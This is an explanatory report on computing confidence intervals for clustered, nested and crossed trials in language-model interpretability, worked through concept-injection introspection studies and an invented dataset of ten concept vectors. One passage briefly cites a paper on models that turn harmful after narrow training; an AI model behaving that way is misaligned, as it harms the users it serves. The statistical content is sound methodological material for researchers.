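# Confidence intervals for nested trials in language model interpretability experiments

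## Where repeated trials come from in interpretability experiments

A confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate, and its width shows how precise the estimate is. The formulas taught in most introductory courses assume that the measurements are independent. Experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often break this assumption. Running a model takes little work, so researchers run it thousands of times. Prompts, test words and trained components take more work to produce, so the thousands of runs share a few dozen of them, and runs that share one tend to give similar results. A survey that questions thirty pupils in each of ten schools has the same problem. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so their 300 answers carry less information than answers from 300 pupils at 300 different schools would.

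This problem is common in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers read the activations, or change them and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

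### One concept-injection experiment, step by step

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can report on its own internal state. Conversation alone cannot settle this, because a model trained on human writing can imitate how people talk about inner life. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, therefore planted a known concept in the model's activations, a technique called concept injection, and checked whether the model mentioned it.

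It starts with a word, say "bread". The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply. Much of that list has nothing to do with bread and would look the same for any request of this form. To remove the common part, the researcher runs the same prompt with 100 other words, averages their activations and subtracts the average:

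concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for the 100 baseline words

The concept vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted such vectors from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model has 62 layers, and each vector has 5,376 numbers.

Next the researcher starts a new conversation and adds the vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs:

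new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The strength is a multiplier, and Lindsey tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A weak injection often has no visible effect, while a very strong one garbles the output or makes the model talk only about the concept. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 and strength 4, the pair that gave the highest success rate in Gemma.

In the conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and lasts through the reply.

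The reply is free text, and in most of these studies another language model, the judge, scores it yes or no. Lindsey's judge passed a reply only if it was coherent and the model claimed to notice an injected thought and named the right concept without having said the word beforehand. In one trial where "ocean" was injected, the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. That counts as a failure, although the vector plainly influenced the text. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to notice an injected thought.

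A trial is one run of the model that yields one scored outcome, and it includes everything from the prompt to the judge's verdict. Models usually pick each token partly at random and may answer differently next time, so a single trial provides little evidence and the researcher repeats it.

### How many trials, and how many of anything else

A single word or concept can be tested many times. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added 771 words to Lindsey's 50 and tested all 821 at many layers and strengths in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, numbering the question from "Trial 1" to "Trial 10" and sampling ten replies for each number.

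Two other groups changed the task. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three smaller models a list of ten labelled tokens, altered the activations at one token, and asked the models which one it was. As a control, they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and switched the injection off before asking the model the question. They used nine concepts, ten separately trained vectors for each concept, and 24 prompts.

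| Experiment | How the runs multiply | Injected runs | Distinct concepts or directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen | 821 concepts × 15 layers × 5 strengths | 61,575 | 821 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama | 821 concepts × 8 layers × 4 strengths | 26,272 | 821 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma | 500 concepts × 10 trial numbers × 10 replies | 50,000 | 500 |
| Zou and colleagues, random-direction control, per model | 3 seeds × 200 directions × 30 prompts × 10 positions | 180,000 | 600 |
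| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, main model | 9 concepts × 10 vectors × 24 prompts | 2,160 | 9 |

The values in the last two columns differ widely in every row. What the trials share determines which column measures the size of the experiment.

### What trials can share

A cluster is a group of trials that share a source of variation. One experiment usually contains several kinds of cluster at once.

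The widest level is the model. All trials on Gemma share the same weights, the numbers fixed by its training, and any peculiarities that come with them. The weights depend partly on the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Another seed would have produced a somewhat different model from the same recipe. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model several times, so most experiments have exactly one model at this level. Components that take less compute to train can be trained repeatedly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues trained ten vectors for each concept, differing only in their seed. A concept vector is therefore itself an estimate and could have come out differently with another seed.

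Trials can also share a concept vector. If Gemma is good at detecting the "bread" vector, all twenty trials with that vector are more likely to succeed. Detection rates vary widely between concepts, from 0% to 100% among the 500 studied by Macar and colleagues.

Prompt wording can matter just as much. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whether it detected an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was only 0.3% after an injection. It was 39.9% when the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. Even the trial number can affect the answer. Macar and colleagues found that calling the question "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples. A study that used that number on every trial would get consistent answers, but they would be worthless as evidence of whether Gemma detects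 injected thoughts.

In a second task, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a line such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and tested whether the model could both name the concept and repeat the line. Some lines may be easier to repeat than others, so trials with the same line also form a cluster.

The lowest level of nesting is the sampled answer. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeating a trial should return the same reply. Lindsey used temperature 0 for the transcripts printed in the paper and temperature 1 for the trials that went into the statistics. Zou and colleagues don't sample; they take whichever permitted answer the model scores highest. They ran 180,000 trials with random directions and 30 control runs without any injection,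 one for each prompt. Running those 30 again would give the same 30 answers, so only new prompts could make the false-alarm rate more precise.

Each trial ends with a judge model grading the reply. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku. Lederman and Mahowald noticed that their judge, which they had told to be lenient, sometimes accepted wrong concepts, and for one experiment they switched to searching the replies for the word itself. A judge that is too lenient raises the rate across all trials. If an experiment uses only one judge, repeating the trials can't reveal this error, and error bars computed from the trials don't include it. The same is true of errors from anything else the experiment has only one of.

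### Nested and crossed levels

These levels fit together in two ways, and the difference decides which statistical methods apply.

Levels are nested when each lower-level unit belongs to only one higher-level unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability paper on models that turn harmful after narrow training, reports a rate based on 670 answers to 52 prompts. Each answer responds to one prompt and isn't matched with an answer to any other, so the answers are nested within prompts. The paper bases its confidence interval for that rate on the 52 prompts.

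Trials can be nested at several levels. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) gives an example from outside language models, in a study of world models, which are systems that predict how a scene will continue. Its 27,000 trials are nested within 4,425 runs, the runs within 704 videos, and the videos within 352 actors. The roughly 38 trials from each video share the same footage, lighting and actor. As the paper points out, an interval that treats all 27,000 trials as independent is too narrow.

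Levels are crossed when every unit of one kind is combined with every unit of another. Lederman and Mahowald's grid combines each of 821 concepts with each of 15 layers and each of 5 strengths. The random-direction control of Zou and colleagues has both crossed and nested levels. Within one seed, each of the 200 directions is combined with each of the 30 prompts at each of the ten positions, so directions, prompts and positions are crossed. But directions are nested in seeds, because a separate set of 200 is drawn for each seed.

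Macar and colleagues also combine crossed and nested factors. They test every concept under the same ten trial numbers, so concepts and trial numbers are crossed. The ten replies for each combination of concept and trial number are nested within that combination.

A practical way to tell crossed from nested factors is to check whether a label means the same thing in every group. "Trial 7" is the same text for "bread" and "ocean", so trials are crossed with concepts. "Reply 7" to "bread" and "reply 7" to "ocean" share only their position in the file, so replies are nested.

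The check is easy to get wrong for concept injection, where the word "bread" can be crossed with models and layers but the "bread" vector cannot. Macar and colleagues always extract a vector from the same version of the model that will receive it, and Lindsey extracts it from the layer where it will be injected. A comparison of layers therefore changes both the vector and the place of injection, and only the word stays the same.

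Some designs are neither fully nested nor fully crossed. For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials, drawing the concept for each at random from the list of 50 words. There is little repetition within one combination, but the same words recur across layers, strengths and models. In the sentence task, Lindsey sampled 50 sentence-word pairs, whereas fully crossing 50 sentences with 50 words would have required 2,500.

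When levels are purely nested, grouping trials by the highest level (here, the actor) keeps all related trials together, because trials from different actors share no video or run. This doesn't work when levels are crossed. A trial with "bread" under "Trial 7" is related to both the other "bread" trials and the other "Trial 7" trials, so grouping by either level separates some related trials.

### The vocabulary of uncertainty

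If a researcher repeated a whole experiment many times, the measured detection rate would differ a little each time. The standard error is how far one experiment's estimate typically falls from the average over all the repetitions. Researchers use a formula to estimate it from a single experiment, so they don't need to run the repetitions.

If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For an average of many measurements, the usual interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above. The 95% describes the method as a whole, since any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and researchers can't tell which.

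Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value when the method is used repeatedly. If the data break the assumptions of a method for computing 95% intervals, its actual coverage may still be 95%, or it may be 80% or 50%, and readers can't tell which from the interval alone.

Error bars in this literature show different quantities. Lindsey's extend one standard error in each direction, while Macar and colleagues use 95% intervals, which would be about twice as long for the same data. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show one standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual results and does not shrink as more results are collected.

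Independence is the assumption that clustered data most often violate. Two trials are independent if learning the outcome of one does not change the odds for the other. Tosses of a bent coin are independent if its bias is already known. Two trials with the same concept vector are generally not independent, because a detection on one suggests that the model tends to detect that vector.

### Ten concept vectors, 200 trials

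The rest of this report applies each method to an invented dataset that is small enough to check by hand. A researcher injects each of ten concept vectors, A to J, into a model and samples 20 replies per vector. The model, layer, injection strength, prompt and judge are the same throughout. A detection is a reply in which, according to the judge, the model reports an injected thought.

| Concept vector | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | All |
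|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in 20 trials | 20 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 of 200 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 95% | 90% | 60% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The design is simple, with replies nested in concept vectors and nothing crossed, but the trials are far from independent. If we pick one of the 84 detections at random, and then another trial with the same vector, the second trial is also a detection 78% of the time. If we start from one of the 116 misses, the second trial is a detection only 16% of the time. Both figures would be near 42% if the trials were independent.

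The researcher now wants to put a margin of error on the 42% detection rate. A standard error describes how much that rate would vary if the experiment ran again, which here could mean at least two things. The researcher could keep the ten vectors and sample 200 new replies. Vectors A, B and C would again score near the top and H, I and J near zero, so the total would hardly change. Or the researcher could draw ten new words and extract ten new vectors. That batch might contain six that the model detects easily, or only one, so the total could be far from 42%. The standard error for the same 84 detections therefore depends on which kind of repetition the researcher means.

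## Fixed test set or wider population: what the interval describes

The two ways of repeating the experiment correspond to different claims. If only the replies are new, the 42% estimates how often the model detects vectors A to J. If the words are new as well, it estimates how often the model detects vectors of this kind in general. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. The sentence "the model detects 42% of injected concepts" could refer to either estimand. Until the researcher specifies which one, nobody can say whether an interval is correct, because it could be meant to contain either of two true values.

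### Both claims on the ten-concept data

Take the claim about these ten vectors first. The only source of error is luck in sampling the replies. Vector D scored 12 out of 20, or 60%, and another 20 replies might have given 11 or 14. For a detection rate p from m replies, the variance (the square of the standard error) is estimated by

variance of one vector's rate = p(1 − p) / (m − 1)

For D that is 0.6 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.0126, and the square root is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The formula divides by m − 1 rather than m because p is an estimate, and dividing by m would make the variance slightly too small on average.

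The researcher samples each vector's replies separately, so the variances add up. For the average over k vectors,

standard error for the fixed set = √( sum of p(1 − p) / (m − 1) ) / k

The ten values of p(1 − p) sum to 0.875. Dividing by 19 gives 0.046, the square root of that is 0.215, and dividing by ten gives 0.0215. So the standard error is 2.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 37.8% to 46.2%.

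Vectors D, E and F contribute about three quarters of that sum. A, H, I and J contribute nothing because each gave the same outcome in all 20 trials, but their true rates may not be exactly 100% or 0%. A vector that the model detects 5% of the time will score 0 out of 20 in about 36% of experiments. The formula's estimate is too low in those experiments and too high in others, but correct on average.

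For the claim about concepts in general, the standard error is about 13 points, based on the spread among the ten rates. Two standard errors either way gives an interval from roughly 16% to 68%.

With 2,000 replies per vector, the error for the fixed set would fall to about 0.2 points, but the error for concepts in general would stay at about 13. If a researcher makes the general claim but reports the fixed-set interval, collecting more replies makes the interval less likely to contain the general rate, because it narrows around the rate for ten particular vectors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes the same effect for prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge model. Standard intervals leave out the variation these cause, and their coverage gets worse as the data grow.

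The textbook formula for a percentage from 200 independent trials gives 3.5 points, which is wrong for both claims. The formula treats differences between vectors as part of the random variation in each trial. This makes the figure too large for the claim about these ten vectors, because the researcher gave each one exactly 20 trials, so the number of trials on easy vectors could not vary by chance. The figure is far too small for the general claim, because the researcher sampled only ten concepts, not 200.

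### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They define benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those. If we treat each concept vector as a question, 2.1 points is the error on the detection rate for the vectors tested, and 13 points is the error on the rate for all potential vectors similar to them.

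Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. A common method takes the average score over n questions and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of n. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes the resulting interval as too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and this method counts that variation as error. The variation causes no error on a fixed benchmark, where the questions are the same every time, but it belongs in the interval for a claim about similar questions, because a different selection might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

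None of this justifies the 3.5 points. The n in the recipe counts questions, and the invented dataset has ten. The recipe would give about 16 points with one reply per vector, and 20 replies per vector bring that down to 13. NIST also notes that more trials per question make an estimate of generalized accuracy more precise. The improvement stops once each question's rate is well known.

The difference between the two errors depends on the task. The models NIST discusses averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether logical statements are valid. The models answered individual penguin questions more consistently across repeats, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty. With equal numbers of questions and repeats, the penguin score is therefore a more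 precise estimate of benchmark accuracy than the Formal Fallacies score, but a less precise estimate of generalized accuracy.

The choice of estimand is sometimes easy to miss because it is part of a statistical model. In *Beyond the Singular* (2025), each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from an unknown distribution, and the benchmark score estimates the mean of that distribution, which is the generalized accuracy. But the paper studies only the effect of generating more answers per prompt, on the grounds that a benchmark's prompts are usually fixed. More answers can't remove the error that comes from which prompts the benchmark contains.

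### Words as a fixed effect

Experimental design has long described this choice as one between fixed and random factors. *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a December 2024 tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, explains these terms for machine learning. A factor is something that can vary in an experiment, and its levels are the values it takes. A factor is fixed if the experimenter is interested in those particular levels. It is random if the levels are a random selection from a large set and the conclusion is meant to hold for new ones. The experimenter holds a constant factor at one value and draws no conclusions about it. In the ten-concept data, the layer, strength, prompt and judge are constant. The concept is fixed if the claim is about those ten concepts, and random if the claim is about a wider population of concepts.

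Psychologists argued about this question for decades, but about words rather than concept vectors. Coleman (1964), in *Generalizing to a Language Population*, complained that studies of language tested whether their results would hold for new people but not for new words. Clark (1973) made the complaint famous as "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose 40 readers see 20 nouns and 20 verbs and recognise the nouns faster. The usual test would show that 40 new readers would probably do the same with the same words, but the published conclusion would be about nouns and verbs in general. If a few of the nouns happened to be very common words, every new group of readers would reproduce the difference, but it would not be evidence about nouns in general.

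Clark's remedy combines two tests. Each yields a number called F, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation to be expected by chance. F1 treats the readers as random, F2 treats the words as random, and the combined value is

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

If F1 is 8 and F2 is 6, min F′ is 48/14, or about 3.4. The threshold for significance is near 4, so the result is significant on each test separately but not on the combined test.

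The replies to Clark were partly about the drawbacks of this caution. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real difference to find. In extreme cases F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which supports Clark. But min F′ was very conservative when the words varied little, so it would often miss a real difference. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues objected that Clark's method assumes random, independent draws of words, while careful experimenters match the words in the two conditions or show every word in both. Chance differences between the words then largely cancel out, and F1 is enough.

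That is a good reply when a study compares two conditions, because the differences between concepts can cancel out. It doesn't apply to a single rate like the 42%, which has no second condition to cancel them.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) made the same complaint about brain imaging in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. They pointed out that the standard analyses ignore variation between the pictures or words that people see in the scanner, so strictly speaking the conclusions hold only for those exact pictures or words. Of 100 randomly chosen articles, 63 used several stimuli in a setting that clearly called for generalising beyond them.

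In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Yarkoni then extended the criticism to everything else that an experiment holds constant. Psychologists word their hypotheses broadly ("cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments"), but their statistics cover only new participants given the same stories, priming words and instructions. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who reviewed the paper, objected that researchers start from a theory, deduce a prediction and test it, and don't infer general statements from samples at all. Yarkoni (2020) replied in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that a confirmed prediction doesn't prove a theory, because something else could have produced the same result. To call the theory probably true, a researcher has to believe that the result would be unlikely if the theory were false, but an odd set of stimuli could have produced it anyway.

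Yarkoni seems to have the stronger argument on that point. *There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022) raised a more difficult objection, which is that nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can generalise to it statistically. In concept injection, this objection applies strongly to prompts, since there is no list of all the ways to ask a model whether it notices an injected thought. It matters less for words, which dictionaries do list. In the ten-vector data, the rates for different concepts run from 0% to 100%, so anyone making a claim about concepts in general has to allow for that variation.

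### How the trials came to be in the sample

Economists have a version of this problem when they group workers by state. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) ask why researchers adjust for state and not, say, for gender. They argue that the need to adjust depends on how units were sampled and how treatments were assigned to them. Correlation within clusters isn't enough, so they reject the usual justification that workers in the same state have similar earnings.

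Sampling is a reason to adjust the standard error for clustering when the population contains clusters that the sample lacks. A random sample of workers from the whole country needs no such adjustment, however similar the workers within a state are. Adjusting anyway "to be safe" can make the interval much too wide. In US census data on 2.6 million people from every state, the standard error for the effect of college on earnings was 0.0012 without an adjustment for states and 0.0269 with the conventional adjustment. The method that Abadie and colleagues propose, which accounts for the sample including every state, gave 0.0035.

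Lindsey's random draws from a list of 50 words resemble the random sample of workers. If each word was drawn independently of the earlier ones, the trials at one layer and strength are independent for any claim about that list, and the textbook formula is correct. The formula is incorrect for claims that also cover words outside the list.

There are cases in between. Let q be the share of the population's clusters that the sample includes. Abadie and colleagues show that the variance is then a mixture:

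variance = q × (variance if no cluster is missing) + (1 − q) × (variance if nearly all are missing)

They derive this for treatment effects, but the same mixture applies to a plain average. Suppose the researcher had drawn the ten words at random from a list of 50, so q is 0.2. The variance is 0.2 × 2.15² + 0.8 × 13.2², or about 140 squared percentage points, and the standard error is 11.8 points. The table gives the standard error of the same 42% under four combinations of claim and design.

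| The claim is about | How the trials arose | Standard error | Estimate ± 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors A to J | 20 replies for each of the ten | 2.1 points | 38% to 46% |
| A list of 50 words | 10 words at random from the list, 20 replies each | 11.8 points | 18% to 66% |
| An open-ended population of words | 10 words at random, 20 replies each | 13.2 points | 16% to 68% |
| An open-ended population of words | 200 words at random, 1 reply each | 3.5 points | 35% to 49% |

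The intervals in the two middle rows should be somewhat wider still, because ten words give only a rough estimate of how much words differ.

The first three rows could describe the same file of 200 results. The file shows how much the vectors differ, but it holds no information about q. Abadie and colleagues write that this information "must come from outside the sample". Computing several standard errors and reporting the largest therefore does not replace deciding what the claim is.

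The other reason to adjust for clustering is the way treatments were assigned. Suppose a researcher compares two prompts by running vectors A to E with one and F to J with the other, and the detection rates are 78% and 6%. The difference may have nothing to do with the prompts, since the first five vectors could be easier to detect. The researcher has to adjust for clustering even if the claim concerns only these ten vectors, because another random split of the vectors between the prompts would have given a very different result. Running every vector with both prompts removes the problem.

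### When the researcher picked the concepts by hand

All of this assumes that researchers drew the words at random. In practice, they often use words they think of themselves. The ten concepts are then not a random sample from any population, and a critic may fairly ask what the 13 points measure.

This objection doesn't apply to the fixed-set interval, because the replies are sampled at random and the interval makes no claim about other words. At temperature 0 the replies don't vary, so one reply per vector gives the exact rate for these ten and the fixed-set error is zero. Any remaining uncertainty is about other words or other conditions.

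Without a random draw, a researcher making the wider claim must assume that the words left out are like the words included, so that someone who saw results for both couldn't tell which were which. Under this assumption, the interval describes how much the detection rate would vary if the same person chose another ten words in the same way. Others can check this by choosing ten more words and running them. But the interval doesn't account for the person's habits. Someone who tends to think of short, concrete nouns will do so in every batch, so the interval will apply to short, concrete nouns even if the paper's title is broader. It also doesn't account for dropping vectors that did badly in a pilot run, which raises the detection rate in a way the standard error doesn't reflect.

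Hand-picking can also make the 13 points too large, because batches that always include two foods, two animals, two emotions and so on may resemble each other more than random batches would. So the figure isn't necessarily a minimum, but it is still a better guide to a general claim than the 2.1 points, which leave out the largest source of variation in the data.

A researcher who wants to avoid the argument can sample at random from a published word list, such as the 5,000 most frequent nouns in English. The interval then describes a specific population of known size, and the researcher doesn't have to imagine other batches to interpret it. No such list exists for prompts. The best available substitute is to have several people write prompts independently and to state that the interval describes prompts written that way.

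## Binomial intervals and the design effect

The textbook standard error of 3.5 points comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of detections when n independent trials all have the same chance of detection. Several confidence intervals are based on this distribution. They differ in how well they work with few trials or with rates near 0% and 100%, but none of them accounts for trials that share a concept vector.

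### Four intervals for a percentage

Let x be the number of detections in n trials and p = x/n the observed rate. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, the precise value behind "about two standard errors". The simplest interval is the Wald interval:

Wald interval = p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 84 detections in 200 trials, the square root is 0.0349 and the interval runs from 35.2% to 48.8%.

The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which can be far from the true rate when n is small. The Wilson interval starts from possible true rates instead. It includes every rate t for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of t, using the standard error that t implies. Solving for the two ends gives

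Wilson interval = [ x + z²/2 ± z √( n p(1 − p) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

For the same data, the Wilson interval is (85.92 ± 13.81) / 203.84, or 35.4% to 48.9%. Because z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is almost the rate we would get after adding two detections and two misses. This adjustment hardly matters with 200 trials, but it does with few. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds 88% of the texts it should find. With 300 texts to find, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

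The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. If an experiment produces x detections, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the true rate at which x or more detections have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer have that probability. For independent trials, its coverage is never below 95% and usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for this reason.

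A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what we believe about the rate before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior, which describes what we should believe afterwards. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is

posterior = Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

The Beta distribution is a family of curves from 0 to 1, with two parameters that set where the curve peaks and how narrow it is. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curve. If the prior and the binomial assumption are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside that interval.

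The table applies all four methods to the pooled data and to two of the ten vectors.

| Method | All vectors, 84 of 200 | Vector G, 2 of 20 | Vector H, 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 35.2% to 48.8% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 35.4% to 48.9% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 35.1% to 49.2% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior | 35.4% to 48.9% | 3.0% to 30.4% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

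For the single vectors, the choice of method matters. The Wald interval for G includes impossible negative rates. As Bowyer and colleagues show, this happens whenever p is below 1 / (1 + n/z²), which is 16% for 20 trials. The Wald interval for H has zero width, although 20 misses can't prove that the model never detects H. The other three methods give sensible answers, and their assumptions hold here because all 20 replies for one vector have the same chance of being a detection and the model samples each one separately.

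Those assumptions fail for the pooled data, and changing the method doesn't help, because each formula uses only the totals, 84 and 200. Suppose six of the vectors had given 8 detections each and the other four had given 9. The total would still be 84 of 200, so all four intervals would be the same, even though detection rates would hardly differ between vectors, whereas in the real data they range from 0% to 100%. An interval that allows for clustering must also use information about which trials belong to the same vector.

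### The variance of an average of correlated trials

Take two trials, each with variance σ². For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the trials, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first. The variance of their average is

variance of the average of two = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

The second trial halves the variance when ρ = 0 but leaves it at σ² when ρ = 1.

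With k clusters of m trials each, each of the km trials adds its own variance, σ², to the variance of the total number of detections. Each trial also adds a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 other trials in its cluster. Trials in different clusters are independent, so they add no covariance.

variance of the total = kmσ² + km(m − 1)ρσ²

The average is the total divided by km, so its variance is this expression divided by (km)²:

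variance of the average = (σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent trials. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample people within neighbourhoods. The standard error grows by its square root. If we divide the number of trials by the design effect, we get the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision:

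effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The step that set the covariance between clusters to zero fails in crossed designs, where trials with different concepts can share a trial number.

To estimate ρ, it helps to see it in another way. Think of each outcome as the overall rate, plus the amount by which its concept vector differs from that rate, plus random variation between replies. Two trials with the same vector share the middle part and nothing else, so their covariance is the variance between vectors. Dividing by the total variance gives

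ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

This is why statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation, and why it is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

### Estimating the intraclass correlation from ten vectors

The usual method is analysis of variance, which compares two averages called mean squares. One measures how far the vectors' rates lie from the overall rate of 0.42:

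between mean square = m × (sum of squared differences) / (k − 1) = 20 × 1.561 / 9 = 3.469

The other measures how much replies vary within a vector. It uses the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten vectors, which is 0.875:

within mean square = m × 0.875 / [k(m − 1)] = 17.5 / 190 = 0.0921

If all ten vectors had the same true rate, the two mean squares would be about equal, because the observed rates would still differ a little by chance. The between mean square is therefore not a pure measure of real differences. On average it equals the within variance plus m times the between variance, so we subtract and divide:

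variance between vectors = (3.469 − 0.0921) / 20 = 0.1688

ρ = 0.1688 / (0.1688 + 0.0921) = 0.65

About two thirds of the variance (0.647) lies between vectors, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.647, or 13.3, and the effective sample size is 200 / 13.3, or about 15. For a claim about concepts in general, the 200 trials provide about as much information as 15 trials on 15 different concepts.

Comparing pairs of trials with the same vector gives a quick check on ρ. The second trial was a detection 78% of the time when the first was a detection, but only 16% of the time when the first was a miss. For yes/no outcomes, the correlation is the difference between these two rates, so ρ is about 0.62. Analysis of variance gives a slightly higher figure because it accounts for the overall rate being estimated from only ten vectors.

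The standard error also roughly agrees with the earlier one. Multiplying 3.5 points by the square root of 13.3 gives 12.7 points, against 13.2 from the spread of the ten rates. They differ because the total variance is 0.244 when calculated as p(1 − p), but 0.261 when calculated as the sum of the two parts from the analysis of variance. Using 0.261 gives exactly 13.2 points.

The estimate of ρ is uncertain with so few vectors. Leaving out vector A lowers it to 0.58, and leaving out E raises it to 0.72. The estimate can also be negative, when the clusters differ less than they would by chance. The second dataset, in which every vector had 8 or 9 detections, gives −0.05. Researchers usually replace a small negative estimate with zero, because it is hard to imagine a real cause that would make trials with the same vector less alike than trials with different vectors.

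None of this applies to the claim about only vectors A to J. Anglin, who studies text classifiers that label several texts written by each person, likewise recommends the adjustment only for researchers who will use the classifier on new people.

### Why more replies per concept stop helping

With m replies, each concept vector contributes the equivalent of

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. For ρ = 0.647 the limit is 1.55.

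| Replies per vector | Total trials on ten vectors | Effective trials per vector | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| no limit | no limit | 1.55 | 15.5 |

Going from 20 to 100 replies per vector adds 800 runs but less than half an effective trial. Using the original 200 runs for 20 vectors with ten replies each would almost double the effective sample size, to 29.

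Extra replies per vector add more information when ρ is smaller. At ρ = 0.05, a vector can contribute up to 20 effective trials, and going from 20 to 100 replies raises its contribution from about 10 to about 17. Even at this ρ, 100 replies per vector give a design effect of about 6, so the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of 2.4.

### Clusters of unequal size

Even when researchers plan the same number of trials for every concept, they may not be able to score them all. Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates only from coherent replies, so a concept that garbles the output more often contributes fewer trials. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked models whether someone had altered their internal computation. In a first check of the method, Mistral 7B gave no usable answer in 17% to 33% of runs, depending on the condition.

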